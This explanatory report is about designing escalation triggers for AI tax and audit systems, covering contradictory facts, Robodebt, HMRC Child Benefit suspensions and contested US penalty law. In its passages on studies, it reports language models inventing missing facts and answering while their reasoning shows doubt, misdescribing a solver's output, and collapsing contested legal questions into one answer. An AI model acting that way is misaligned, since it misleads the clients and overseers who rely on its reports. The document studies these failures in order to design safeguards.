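The first four models were accurate on clean cases, but they gave the clean-case answer in 63 to 76 percent of the contradictory cases. They hardly ever gave that answer when a number was missing, but they didn't always abstain. Qwen3.7-Plus answered $0 in 47 percent of the cases with a missing number, and a return that shows no tax due may not look suspicious. The last two models answered without reasoning step by step and got most clean cases wrong, so their abstentions on contradictory cases probably reflect general uncertainty.

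Sadowski and Chudziak then gave each model the same cases in a separate call and asked it only to check whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, not to calculate anything. The four accurate models flagged 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini now pointed out that Alice's file listed the couple as filing both jointly and separately.

A simple safeguard is therefore to run both calls and, if the second reports a contradiction, discard the calculated tax and abstain. With this check, the six models abstained on 71 to 83 percent of the contradictory cases. The check requires one extra call per case and loses some correct answers, because it sometimes reports a contradiction that isn't there. Accuracy on clean cases fell by 5.1 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 4.0 for Kimi K2.5 and at most 0.4 for the others.

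Even a low rate of false alarms can make most reviews needless when few returns contain contradictions. If 20 of a firm's 1,000 returns contained one, a check with GPT-5 mini's rates would flag about 15 of them, along with 54 of the 980 sound returns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which raised no false alarms on the clean cases, would flag about 16 returns, all with real contradictions.

The researchers deliberately ignored the check's reports of missing facts. Across the six models, the check reported something missing in 80 percent of the clean cases, usually a detail such as the taxpayer's age, blindness or itemised deductions. A strict reader could want those details, but a firm that escalated every such report would send most of its sound returns to a human reviewer. A firm should first test whether the missing detail could change the tax.

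Rerunning the calculation is a poor substitute for the check. Sadowski and Chudziak caught only 11 to 35 percent of the contradictions by looking for disagreement between three runs of the same model. The comparison somewhat favours the check, because four of the six models ran at a setting that makes their answers nearly identical from run to run.

The contradictions in this study were artificial. The researchers inserted blunt sentences from a fixed list, which made the conflicts much easier to spot than in real cases, where a client might mention a separation in one email and a joint return in another. They left out conflicting numbers, such as two purchase prices, because a reader could take the second as a correction. The check did worst on dependants, where the accurate models flagged 30 to 59 percent of conflicts. Some of the dependant conflicts weren't strict contradictions, since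 a taxpayer can have a child who doesn't legally count as a dependant.

None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026, and a newer model may detect more contradictions while it calculates. A firm can test its current model by adding contradictions to its own finished returns and running the model on them with and without the check.

### Reasoning and invented assumptions

Reasoning led the models in Lei and colleagues' test to answer more questions they should have refused. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in models from 2024 and early 2025. The benchmark has over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, including mathematics problems with necessary information removed. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the versions without this training, although they solved more of the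 answerable problems. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones.

The reasoning models often made up the missing information and used it to solve the problem. Their written reasoning sometimes included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution and still answer it. A likely cause is training that rewards correct final answers, which gives a model little incentive to abstain.

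Escalating whenever a model's reasoning shows doubt could catch more uncertainty but also cause more false alarms. Kirichenko and colleagues found both when they included the reasoning in their scoring, and the false alarms came particularly from a model trained to stop and question itself. Instructions that described when to abstain worked better, increasing abstention without many more refusals of answerable questions, though the researchers doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness.

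Models also fill smaller gaps with assumptions that sound reasonable but that nobody has confirmed. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models for this on confidentiality agreements. The models had to decide whether a clause proved a statement, contradicted it or did neither. One clause allowed the recipient to use information only for the purpose the other party had disclosed it for. That doesn't prove that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state the purpose.

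With a simple prompt, the models wrongly treated an unproven statement as proven in 12 to 30 percent of all the examples. They made the reverse mistake in 1 to 10 percent. In tax, a model might read that a client "bought at the launch" and assume the launch price, when the client bought a week later.

The researchers also had the models translate each clause into formal logic, then ran the translations through a solver, a program that checks what follows from a set of logical statements. This made the results more cautious. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly accepted unproven statements in 1 percent of the examples, down from 12 percent, but failed to recognise proven ones in about 22 percent, up from 10 percent. A tax firm using this method would miss fewer gaps but ask more unnecessary questions. The models could also invent assumptions when translating.

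When Wang and colleagues asked models to classify statements by running a solver, every model sometimes reported a conclusion that differed from the solver's output, at rates from 15 percent to over 50 percent. An inspector should therefore look for the solver's own output in the log and not rely on a model's description of it.

People find these judgments difficult too. Two trained annotators disagreed on 19 percent of the examples, mostly over whether a clause proved a statement or only made it plausible. Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would change the answer, then asking a lawyer about only those. They haven't tested this with lawyers, but it would suit tax work well. A reviewer given a whole return has to search for the problem, which takes much longer than answering a note that the tax is $150 if the shares cost $9,000 and $1,200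 if they cost $2,000, and that nothing in the file shows which.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government replaces a missing fact with an assumption. The Department of Human Services used the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated how it worked and why it lasted so long. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

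Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the income employers reported, often as one figure for the whole year. The department's software compared this figure with the income people had declared while on benefits. If the two didn't match, the department told the person to go online and explain. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. It then recorded an overpayment for any fortnight in which this average exceeded the permitted income.

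Suppose a student earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses the job and lives on benefits from January to June. The student correctly declares no income for those 13 fortnights. The employer reports A$26,000 for the full financial year, and the software spreads this evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rate), the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, even though the student owes nothing. The department could also add a 10 percent penalty of A$585.

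A mismatch between two records is a good reason to ask questions. For years before Robodebt, the department's officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required employers to provide detailed pay records. Robodebt kept the matching but dropped most of this work. The department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

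The department did contact people, but its letters told them to check their employer's name and the amount they had earned in the period, not their income in each fortnight. Some confirmed the amount because it was correct for the year. Nobody warned them that the software would then spread it over fortnights in which they hadn't worked. Their confirmation had no information value because it left their fortnightly income as uncertain as before.

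Many other people never answered. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent made contact. Some had moved since they last claimed benefits, and the department was writing to their old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. To push people online, it also left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

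The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Accuracy based on the available information is the wrong test for deciding whether missing facts require human review, because a calculation can be consistent with the file and still be badly wrong if the file lacks the fact that decides the case.

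Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. *Operation Myrtleford* (National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026) found that one official intentionally misled the department while it was preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averages could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's earnings were steady.

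The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people affected by the scheme also received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the new sum.

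The refunds averaged about A$1,960 per person. If income averaging had produced a false debt of that size in only one case in four, an enquiry that settled the facts would have been worth up to roughly A$490. Getting pay records from an employer would surely have cost less in many cases. The department saved r by not asking, but it did not count most of L, which fell on people who had to disprove a debt or pay it.

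### Endless requests, silence and lost records

Robodebt required too little work from its own staff, but a facts trigger can also create too much work for everyone else. A system that requests every missing detail will bother people about facts that can't change the result, and each reply may lead to another question. A firm can limit this by sending its questions together and repeating one only if another attempt is likely enough to succeed. In the share-sale example, a second $25 letter isn't worth sending if the chance of a useful reply has fallen to 5 percent. The firm should also consider the client's time when deciding whether to ask again. After a set number of attempts, a person should decide on the available evidence and record which figures are estimates.

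Deadlines cause more serious harm when silence counts as an admission, as it does in the IRS's postal audits. Silence can be weak evidence of a debt. Suppose clients whose shares cost $2,000 are twice as likely to ignore an enquiry as those whose shares cost $9,000, say 80 percent against 40 percent. Silence then raises the probability of the $2,000 price from 30 to about 46 percent:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46

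The $9,000 price is still more likely, even though clients with more to hide reply less often. Charging every silent client the higher tax would be wrong more than half the time.

Britain recently had to change a rule of this kind. HMRC compares Child Benefit claims with Home Office travel records to find parents who have moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRCs use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that the first full rollout began in August 2025 with 23,794 enquiries. When travel records suggested that a family had left the country but the family still claimed to live there, HMRC trusted the records and suspended payments before asking. Some of the records came from airline bookings that nobody had used. HMRC wrongly suspended payments for more than 17,000 families, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands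 of families wrongly targeted*.

HMRC apologised and changed its process. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that HMRC now contacts parents first and gives them a month to confirm that they live in the country before it suspends payments. It also promised to simplify its 70-question form. These changes should prevent many mistakes, but a family that never receives the letter could still lose its payments after the month. A designer can reduce that risk by having the system try a second source, such as a school or a doctor's surgery, when a deadline passes, and send the case to a person if that fails.

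Some people reply promptly but cannot prove their answers. Under Robodebt, the department asked for payslips from up to five years earlier, though its own website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. The department, unlike the recipients, had legal powers to demand pay records from employers. Whoever can get a record most easily should be responsible for finding it, and under Robodebt that was usually the department.

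If no record exists, requesting it again is pointless, but a reviewer can weigh bank statements, an old contract or a consistent account of events, and may get closer to the truth than a default figure would. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency record circumstances that affect a person's ability to respond to compliance checks, and that staff hold off on recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery. An escalation rule can apply both recommendations by sending such cases to a reviewer early and pausing the automatic deadline in the meantime.

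Escalating cases when facts are missing also gives people a reason to invent figures. A client who enters $9,000 as the purchase price without checking avoids the letter they would have received for leaving it blank. A bank customer can likewise avoid questions by filling the gaps in a file with guesses. To catch these guesses, the firm has to ask some clients to prove figures that look complete, concentrating on those that would change the tax most if they were wrong.

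## Escalate contested legal questions

The law can be unsettled even when every fact in a case is documented. Suppose the dentist has kept every receipt for the disputed $20,000 deduction. More evidence won't settle whether the deduction is allowed, because the appeals courts disagree. The contested-law trigger should escalate this deduction, but not questions that are only hard, unfamiliar or badly researched.

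| Situation | Example | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Depreciation on 40 machines bought and sold over ten years | A tax engine or a specialist |
| Unfamiliar | A new tax credit with clear rules that the system has never handled | Reading the rules |
| Badly researched | The software finds a decision but not the later one that overruled it | A better search |
| Contested | Two appeals courts disagree, and neither binds this taxpayer | A ruling, a new law, or a choice about how to act without one |

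Incomplete research can make a settled question look contested. In 2016 a divided US Tax Court held that the IRS could determine a penalty before a supervisor had approved it. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2017, and the Tax Court then reversed itself, as Tax Controversy 360's *IRS Required to Obtain Supervisory Approval to Assert Penalties* (2017) reported. Software that found the first two decisions but missed the reversal would report a conflict that had already ended. Conversely, software that finds only the decision allowing the dentist's deduction will treat a contested question as settled.

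A designer can reduce both errors by making the software follow the same steps for every question:

1. State the question narrowly enough for a court to answer yes or no.
2. Find the authorities on each side, with their dates and later history.
3. Remove any that a higher court has reversed or a new law has replaced.
4. Check whether one of those left binds this taxpayer.
5. If none does and they still conflict, calculate the tax under each answer.

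A contested legal question needs to go to a human reviewer only if the two possible answers lead to different results. For example, if a dentist's practice made a large loss this year and can't use the loss in any other year, a disputed deduction saves no tax, so nobody needs to decide whether it is allowed.

### Signs of a real dispute

The evidence for a dispute is mostly public, so an inspector can check it without access to the AI model.

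| Evidence | Where to find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Courts have given different answers | Published decisions and their later history | A higher court may have reversed one of them |
| An appeal is pending | The court's list of cases | People also appeal hopeless cases |
| The agency rejects a court's ruling | IRS announcements | The agency may say nothing and still disagree |
| Someone has filed a reasoned contrary argument | Returns, petitions and public comments | The author may only want a delay |

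Conflicting decisions are the strongest evidence that a legal question is contested, but software that compares only the courts' conclusions can miss a conflict, so it has to compare their reasoning too. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, limited a self-employment tax break for limited partners with significant managerial roles. A recent Fifth Circuit ruling had reached a similar conclusion. Yet practitioners saw a split between the two rulings that the IRS, the Supreme Court or Congress would have to resolve, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Forges Own Path In Limited Partner Tax Ruling*.

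A pending appeal is much weaker evidence that a question is contested, because it shows only that one party disagrees. It is more useful as a reminder to check the question again when the court rules. If the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, the lower court's decision stands, but the refusal sets no precedent and the question can remain contested elsewhere.

The IRS sometimes announces that it won't follow a court's decision in other cases, which it calls nonacquiescence. The question is then contested even though only one court has ruled, because the court and the agency support different answers. A regulation that plainly answers a question normally settles it, but a designer should treat the question as contested again once a court has rejected the regulation. *The Invalidity of the Extraordinary Disposition Rules*, from Current Federal Tax Developments, describes a 2026 Tax Court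 decision that rejected Treasury rules limiting a deduction for dividends.

A contrary filing alone shouldn't fire the trigger, since anyone can write one. It should prompt a search for the authorities it cites.

### Grades of support and disclosure

US tax law grades the support for a position on a return, and the grade affects whether the taxpayer owes a penalty if the position fails. A position has a *reasonable basis* if it rests reasonably on at least one relevant authority; being merely arguable is not enough. It has *substantial authority* if the authorities for it carry substantial weight compared with those against it. It is *more likely than not* correct if its chance of success on the merits exceeds 50 percent. Treasury regulations give a number only for this last grade, but advisers often put reasonable basis at roughly 20 percent and substantial authority at roughly 40 percent.

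Statutes, regulations, court decisions and IRS rulings count towards the grade of legal support for a tax position. A law firm's opinion doesn't count, although the authorities it cites may. By the same logic, a language model's view that a deduction is allowed doesn't add to the legal support for it.

Suppose the dentist's disputed deduction is $50,000 instead of $20,000, so it saves $15,000 of tax. If the deduction fails, the correct tax is $105,000. The $15,000 understatement is more than 10 percent of that, and the 20 percent penalty comes to $3,000.

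| Support for the deduction | Penalty if not disclosed | Penalty if disclosed | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasonable basis | $3,000 | $3,000 | Leave the deduction out |
| Reasonable basis | $3,000 | $0 | Escalate, so that a person can discuss disclosure with the client |
| Substantial authority | $0 | $0 | Escalate if the other side also has substantial authority |
| More likely than not | $0 | $0 | The same |

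The dentist owes the $15,000 and interest regardless of the grade. Disclosure usually means describing the position on Form 8275, or on Form 8275-R if it contradicts a regulation. Disclosure doesn't protect a tax shelter, and a preparer who signs a return with a tax-shelter position can face a penalty unless it was reasonable to believe that the position was more likely than not correct.

On a contested question, a lawyer may be no better than the software at predicting what a court will do, so e and h are about equal and the formula (e − h)L gives a review almost no value. But under these rules, the lawyer can reduce L by recommending disclosure. If the deduction has only a reasonable basis and a 70 percent chance of failing, disclosing it saves an average of $2,100 in penalties when the IRS examines it.

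Some clients would prefer not to disclose a position, because disclosure may attract an examination. The regulations don't allow anyone to consider the chance of escaping an audit when grading a position. A system that minimised the client's expected cost would include that chance, so a designer has to exclude it explicitly.

A checklist can also cause a contested legal question to be skipped. In *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), a United States Tax Court case, a company claimed a capital loss of $651.2 million and described the transaction on Form 8886, which taxpayers use to report certain transactions to the IRS. The IRS agent's worksheet covered disclosure only on Form 8275 or 8275-R. The agent correctly answered that the company had attached neither, and the instructions were then to skip the question about a reasonable basis. The IRS later determined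 a penalty of about $45.6 million. The court left the company's reasonable-basis defence for trial, so whether the disclosure was adequate is undecided. A program that follows a worksheet like this would skip the same question every time, so it should escalate whenever a taxpayer claims to have disclosed a position in a way the worksheet doesn't cover.

### One dispute, four circuits

Federal appeals courts each cover a region called a circuit and can interpret the same law differently, so whether to escalate a question can depend on where the taxpayer lives. One example is the dispute over when a supervisor must approve an IRS penalty. Section 6751(b) requires approval before assessment and sets no other deadline. In 2020 the Tax Court required approval earlier, before the IRS formally tells the taxpayer that it has decided on a penalty.

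The appeals courts for the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits rejected that deadline in 2022, followed by the Tenth in January 2023 and the Fifth in July 2025. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, a supervisor must approve the penalty before assessment or, if earlier, before losing the discretion to approve or refuse it. A supervisor usually loses that discretion when the IRS mails the notice of deficiency.

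The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2026) describes a penalty that the courts rejected and later upheld, although the dates in the file had not changed since 2012. An IRS agent concluded that Stanley and Zmira Battat had underpaid their 2008 tax by more than $1.7 million. On November 28, 2011, the agent sent them a letter proposing a 20 percent penalty, which would be about $340,000. The supervisor approved it ten days later, and the notice of deficiency followed in April 2012. In May 2021 the Tax Court ruled against the penalty because the approval came after the letter. The Eleventh Circuit then rejected the Tax Court's deadline in another case, the Tax Court withdrew its ruling, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the approval in September 2025.

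The Tax Court follows the precedent of the appeals court that would hear the taxpayer's appeal. Which court that is depends on where an individual lived when they petitioned the Tax Court, or on a company's principal place of business. Computer Sciences was based in Virginia, in the Fourth Circuit, which has not ruled directly on the deadline. According to the preamble to the 2024 IRS regulation, the Tax Court kept applying its own deadline in cases from the Third, Fourth and Eighth Circuits after three other circuits had rejected it.

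The table shows how four circuits would probably treat a penalty included in a notice of deficiency.

| When the supervisor approved | Ninth | Tenth | Eleventh | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first formal letter | In time | In time | In time | In time |
| After the letter, before the case moved to IRS Appeals | In time | In time | In time | Contested |
| After the move to IRS Appeals, before the notice of deficiency | Contested | In time | In time | Contested |
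| After the notice, before assessment | Probably too late | Probably too late | Undecided | Too late |

The third row marks the Ninth Circuit as contested because the Tax Court has suggested that an examiner's supervisor may lose discretion when a case moves to the Independent Office of Appeals, the part of the IRS that hears taxpayers' objections. The Treasury says that suggestion is factually wrong.

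The 2024 regulation sets the same deadline for supervisor approval everywhere, the day the IRS mails the notice. It should cover any penalty still before the Tax Court, because it applies by date of assessment and the IRS can't assess the penalty until the case ends. But the Tax Court hasn't clearly given up its own deadline, the first formal communication of the penalty. In the Computer Sciences case, the court didn't have to choose between the two deadlines because the supervisor had signed before the first formal letter. In a 2026 estate tax case, it again compared the approval date with the first formal communication, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Valuation and Penalty Controversies in Estate Tax Examinations*. The supervisor had signed about a month before that communication, so the penalty would have survived under either deadline.

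The Supreme Court declined to hear the Fifth Circuit case, *Swift*, on April 20, 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Passes on Case Challenging IRS Penalty Approval* (2026) reported. The parties disagreed about whether the appeals courts were in conflict. The taxpayers argued in their *Reply Brief* (2026) that they would win under the Second Circuit's approach. Responding to a similar argument from the Battats, the Department of Justice said that every circuit to address the question had adopted the same rule. The government has the better argument on the deadline, because the Second Circuit also accepts approval up to the notice of deficiency. The remaining conflict is between the appeals courts and the Tax Court. A program that relied on only one side's filings would misstate which courts disagree.

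Suppose an accounting firm's software checks penalty notices for clients and finds a supervisor's approval dated ten days after the first formal letter. If the client lives in Florida, which is in the Eleventh Circuit, the software can report that an objection to the date would almost certainly fail. If the client lives in Virginia, the software should send the case to a lawyer. If the client's location isn't on file, the software should apply the facts trigger first, because asking the client may make a lawyer unnecessary.

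The IRS can avoid the dispute by getting approval before it sends the first formal letter. Suppose examiners propose 1,000 penalties and drop 300 after hearing from the taxpayers. Early approval means 300 extra reviews, which cost $45,000 at $150 each. If the IRS would have lost 20 penalties of $3,600 each because of late approval, early approval saves $72,000.

Related questions keep appearing. In 2026 the Second Circuit held that IRS appeals officers must verify a supervisor's approval even after a court's decision on what the taxpayer owes is final, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Absolute Mandate of Section 6330(c)(1) Verification*. The Tax Court had not required this. A firm therefore needs to list each contested question with its circuits, dates and next expected ruling, and name someone to keep the list current.

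### Whether AI notices a dispute

Letting the model decide whether a question is contested would be easier. One common method is to ask the same question several times and escalate if the answers differ. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) is a good test of this method, although it was a study of consistency, not escalation. It used 500 federal appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented. An AI model summarised each case in five paragraphs, with changed names and the strongest arguments for each side. Three other models then each answered which party should win, 20 times per case, at settings meant to make their answers as repeatable as possible.

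| Model | Questions on which its answer changed | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Judges had disagreed on all 500 questions, so a perfect detector would have flagged every one. Repeated sampling with Claude 3.5 would have flagged 53. The most consistent model would have flagged the fewest, because it usually gave the same answer each time it was asked a question.

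Running the model more times can reveal a legal dispute only if its answer sometimes changes. If it gives the less common answer 30 percent of the time, three runs will all agree about 37 percent of the time, while 20 runs will almost never all agree. If it gives that answer 5 percent of the time, even 20 runs will all agree about 36 percent of the time.

Whether a model changes its answer also depends more on the model than on the law. All three models changed their answers on only 24 questions, compared with about 11.5 expected if they had varied independently. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently in each answer. A reviewer who reads only one of those answers cannot tell that another run favoured the other party.

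The study included no unanimous decisions, so it can't show how often the method raises false alarms. As with contradictory facts, false alarms could outnumber real disputes. If 20 of 1,000 legal questions are contested, and a system's answers change on 40 percent of those and 10 percent of the others, the method flags 8 real disputes and 98 settled questions.

If a firm reworded the question instead of repeating it, almost every question would be flagged for review. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes that depended on the ordinary meaning of a word, wording each question in nine ways. Some versions reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and others asked whether the person was *not* covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers at least once. Some wordings were confusing,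 particularly those with two negatives, but even without the four that caused the most disagreement, the answers were unanimous for only 33 percent of items.

With the simplest wording, by contrast, three of the 15 models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes, so repeated sampling could make them look perfectly reliable.

The researchers also compared the models with people, using an earlier survey with about 30 answers to each dispute. GPT-4 did best: its probabilities explained 60 percent of the variation in how many people thought the person was covered. They could also predict the majority's answer 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing "covered". In one dispute, paint leaked from a cracked bathtub and the policy covered water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 percent of people agreed. Most of the models were small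 or old by 2026 standards, and the researchers deliberately chose ones with little training beyond the basics, so the results are better evidence of a risk in the method than of how current systems perform.

Newer models still struggle when authorities conflict. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on research questions written by practising US lawyers, which the agents answer using case-law and web searches. An answer passes only if it contains everything the lawyers' marking scheme requires. Across all models, 28.4 percent of answers passed, but only 20.7 percent did on questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states. Every model's pass rate was 6 to 17 percentage points lower on these questions than on the rest. The best model overall, Claude Opus 5, passed 55.3 percent of all questions, though it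 earned 90.6 percent of the available marks when partial answers counted.

AI agents did better on questions about whether a rule was still good law, with a pass rate of 27.3 percent. This suggests that they may be more useful for checking the history of each authority than for deciding how conflicting authorities fit together. The benchmark has no separate tax category, and another AI model grades the answers, so a firm should repeat the comparison on its own tax questions.

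*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) reports more encouraging results. Three law-trained annotators classified 220 US Supreme Court opinions on 14 questions, such as whether an opinion followed a law's text or its purpose. They could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Ten models answered the same questions. Every model chose "Hard to Say" more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers.

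Giving models a way to express doubt may therefore reveal some disagreements that repeated sampling misses. But the questions were about how judges reason, not about who should win. There were only three possible answers, so when all three annotators differed, one of them must have chosen "Hard to Say". The models may have been responding, like that annotator, to a lack of evidence in the opinion.

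Another part of the study shows how easily a model's answer can leave out a dispute. When Zheng and colleagues described each case and asked the central legal question without identifying a judge, the models gave the Court's answer 91 percent of the time, which the researchers think was mostly due to memorization. Adding a profile of a particular judge's legal outlook raised the models' accuracy in predicting dissenting judges' answers from 9 to 41 percent. A model that presents only the majority view may therefore still be able to argue the other side if asked.

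On this evidence, a designer shouldn't use a model's confidence or consistency to decide whether a legal question is contested and should go to a human reviewer. The model can search for authorities, check their history and write the best argument for each side. Ordinary code can then apply the five steps and check the question against the firm's list of known disputes.

### Why a person should decide, and the reply

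A model that picks one side of a contested question can hide the dispute from the people it affects. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the human processes that would normally decide between them. If tax software always treats the dentist's deduction as forbidden, thousands of clients may never learn that one appeals court allows it. Few of them would claim it, so fewer cases would reach the courts that could settle the question.

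There are three main reasons to leave the decision to a person. First, the law gives officials and judges the power to interpret tax statutes and lets taxpayers choose which lawful position to claim, but it gives a software company neither role. Second, people can give the reasons they acted on, while a model's answer and explanation may both change on the next run. Third, a named official or preparer can be held responsible. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that a model applies its choice on a huge scale and that users often treat its confident answer as final.

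The obvious reply is that officials disagree too. The Tax Court reversed its own reading of section 6751(b) within about a year, and the Battats' penalty fell and came back on the same facts. Individual reviewers would add more variation. If 60 percent of a tax office's reviewers would allow a deduction and 40 percent would refuse it, two identical taxpayers with randomly chosen reviewers have a 48 percent chance of getting different answers:

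2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

A published default would treat them alike. The office would choose one answer, publish it with reasons and apply it to everyone until a court ruled. Anyone who disagreed could appeal. The 2024 approval regulation works much like this. The Treasury wanted a uniform rule across the country, published a proposal, considered eight written comments and held a hearing. Most commenters disliked the deadlines, but they knew what the rule would be, who had made it and why.

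This reply is a convincing argument against sending every contested case to whichever reviewer is free, but a much weaker one for letting a model choose the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that someone often has to settle on one meaning, but are concerned that a model does it without identifiable authors, traceable reasons or a chance to contest the result. A tax office can provide all three if a responsible official sets the default and software only applies it.

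A default can still be unfair, because a wrong one affects everyone and those who can afford an adviser are the most likely to appeal. The tax office can reduce this unfairness by stating on each affected assessment that the question is contested, and by keeping those cases open until a court rules, as Germany does with provisional assessments. In the US, a taxpayer who pays under the less favourable reading can often file a protective refund claim, which preserves the right to a refund if a court later rules in their favour. Software could prepare the claim automatically for every affected client.

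A tax adviser shouldn't impose a default on clients in the same way. Two dentists may reasonably choose differently, one claiming the deduction with disclosure and the other paying the tax to avoid an argument. The firm can standardise its legal analysis, but each client should make the choice.

### Measuring errors before a court rules

The usual way to count missed escalations requires a ruling. Without one, a firm can instead count the answers to contested questions that took effect without review. To do this, it needs a set of questions that specialists have already marked as contested or settled, including some that are hard but settled. The firm then measures how many contested questions and how many settled ones the trigger flags.

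A reviewer can also check, without waiting for the final ruling, whether the system found the main authorities on both sides, identified the right circuit, removed overruled decisions and gave the position a defensible grade of support. An answer that fails these checks is poor even if the court later agrees with its conclusion.

When specialists disagree, the firm should keep all their answers, as Zheng and colleagues did, instead of making them agree on one. Suppose two of three tax lawyers expect a court to allow a deduction and the third expects it to refuse. The firm counts "allow" as 1 and "refuse" as 0. It then squares the difference between the system's stated probability of "allow" and each lawyer's answer, and averages the squares to get a score, where lower is better.

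| System's stated chance that the court allows the deduction | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 |
| 67% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.44 |

The system gets the best possible score by reporting the lawyers' actual split. The score measures how well the system reflects informed opinion, which may be wrong. Three lawyers are too few for a reliable score on one question, so the firm should average the results over many questions.

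The firm can run a harder test on disputes that courts have already decided. It gives the system only the authorities that existed before the ruling and compares the system's assessment with the court's decision. For the penalty-approval dispute in 2021, a good answer would have been that the Tax Court would reject a late approval but that the appeals courts might not. A system that was certain the penalty was invalid would have matched the Tax Court but been badly wrong about several later appeals. Models can often reproduce famous outcomes from their training data, so the firm should use rulings issued after the model's training ended. Changing the names also helps, but a model may still identify the case from its facts.

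While a legal question is in dispute, the system should record its estimated probability of the outcome and the date, and the firm should score that estimate after the ruling. The firm can also use the record to find the returns that the ruling affects. US taxpayers generally have three years from filing to claim a refund, so a firm that finds those returns too late may not be able to recover the money.

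### Objections that shouldn't force a review

If every objection forced a review, anyone could fill the reviewers' queue by disputing settled law. The risk is growing because AI can write a long, well-organised objection in seconds, sometimes citing cases that don't exist. Under the 2024 regulation, a reply must challenge the penalty or the underlying tax to bring a supervisor into an automated case, but this prevents only the easiest abuse.

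A system can require more without requiring the taxpayer to be right. An objection should lead to a legal review if it meets three conditions:

- It identifies a question that affects this taxpayer's bill.
- It relies on at least one real authority that is still valid.
- No court that binds the taxpayer has already rejected the argument.

Software can check the citations in an objection and compare its argument with those courts have repeatedly rejected. The IRS publishes a list of frivolous positions, such as the claim that paying income tax is voluntary, and filing a return based on one can bring a $5,000 penalty. An objection that only repeats such an argument should get a standard reply that gives the reasons and explains how to appeal. If 500 people send the same new argument, the system should group their letters so a lawyer can consider the question once.

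The second condition would be unfair to people without advisers if the system applied it literally. The dentist might correctly write that "a court allowed this for someone else" without citing the decision. The system should search for the decision before rejecting the letter, and send the letter to a person if the taxpayer's meaning is unclear.

A filter like this will also miss some objections that should be escalated. Suppose 1,000 objections arrive, of which 20 raise a real dispute. Reviewing them all at $150 each would cost $150,000. If the filter sends 60 to a reviewer, including 18 of the 20, the reviews cost $9,000, but two taxpayers with good arguments get a standard refusal. Those two may well have explained themselves badly, so the refusal should let them ask for a human reviewer without having to cite any law.

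## Adapt the triggers to financial audits and money-laundering checks

The three triggers still work in financial audits and money-laundering checks, but a designer has to set them differently because mistakes have different consequences there. A mistake on a tax return usually costs the taxpayer or the treasury about the amount of the error. Financial audits protect investors and lenders, who may lose far more than that if an error changes their decisions. In money-laundering checks, a missed crime harms people who have no dealings with the bank, and a false alarm can lock an innocent customer out of their account.

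### How auditors set materiality

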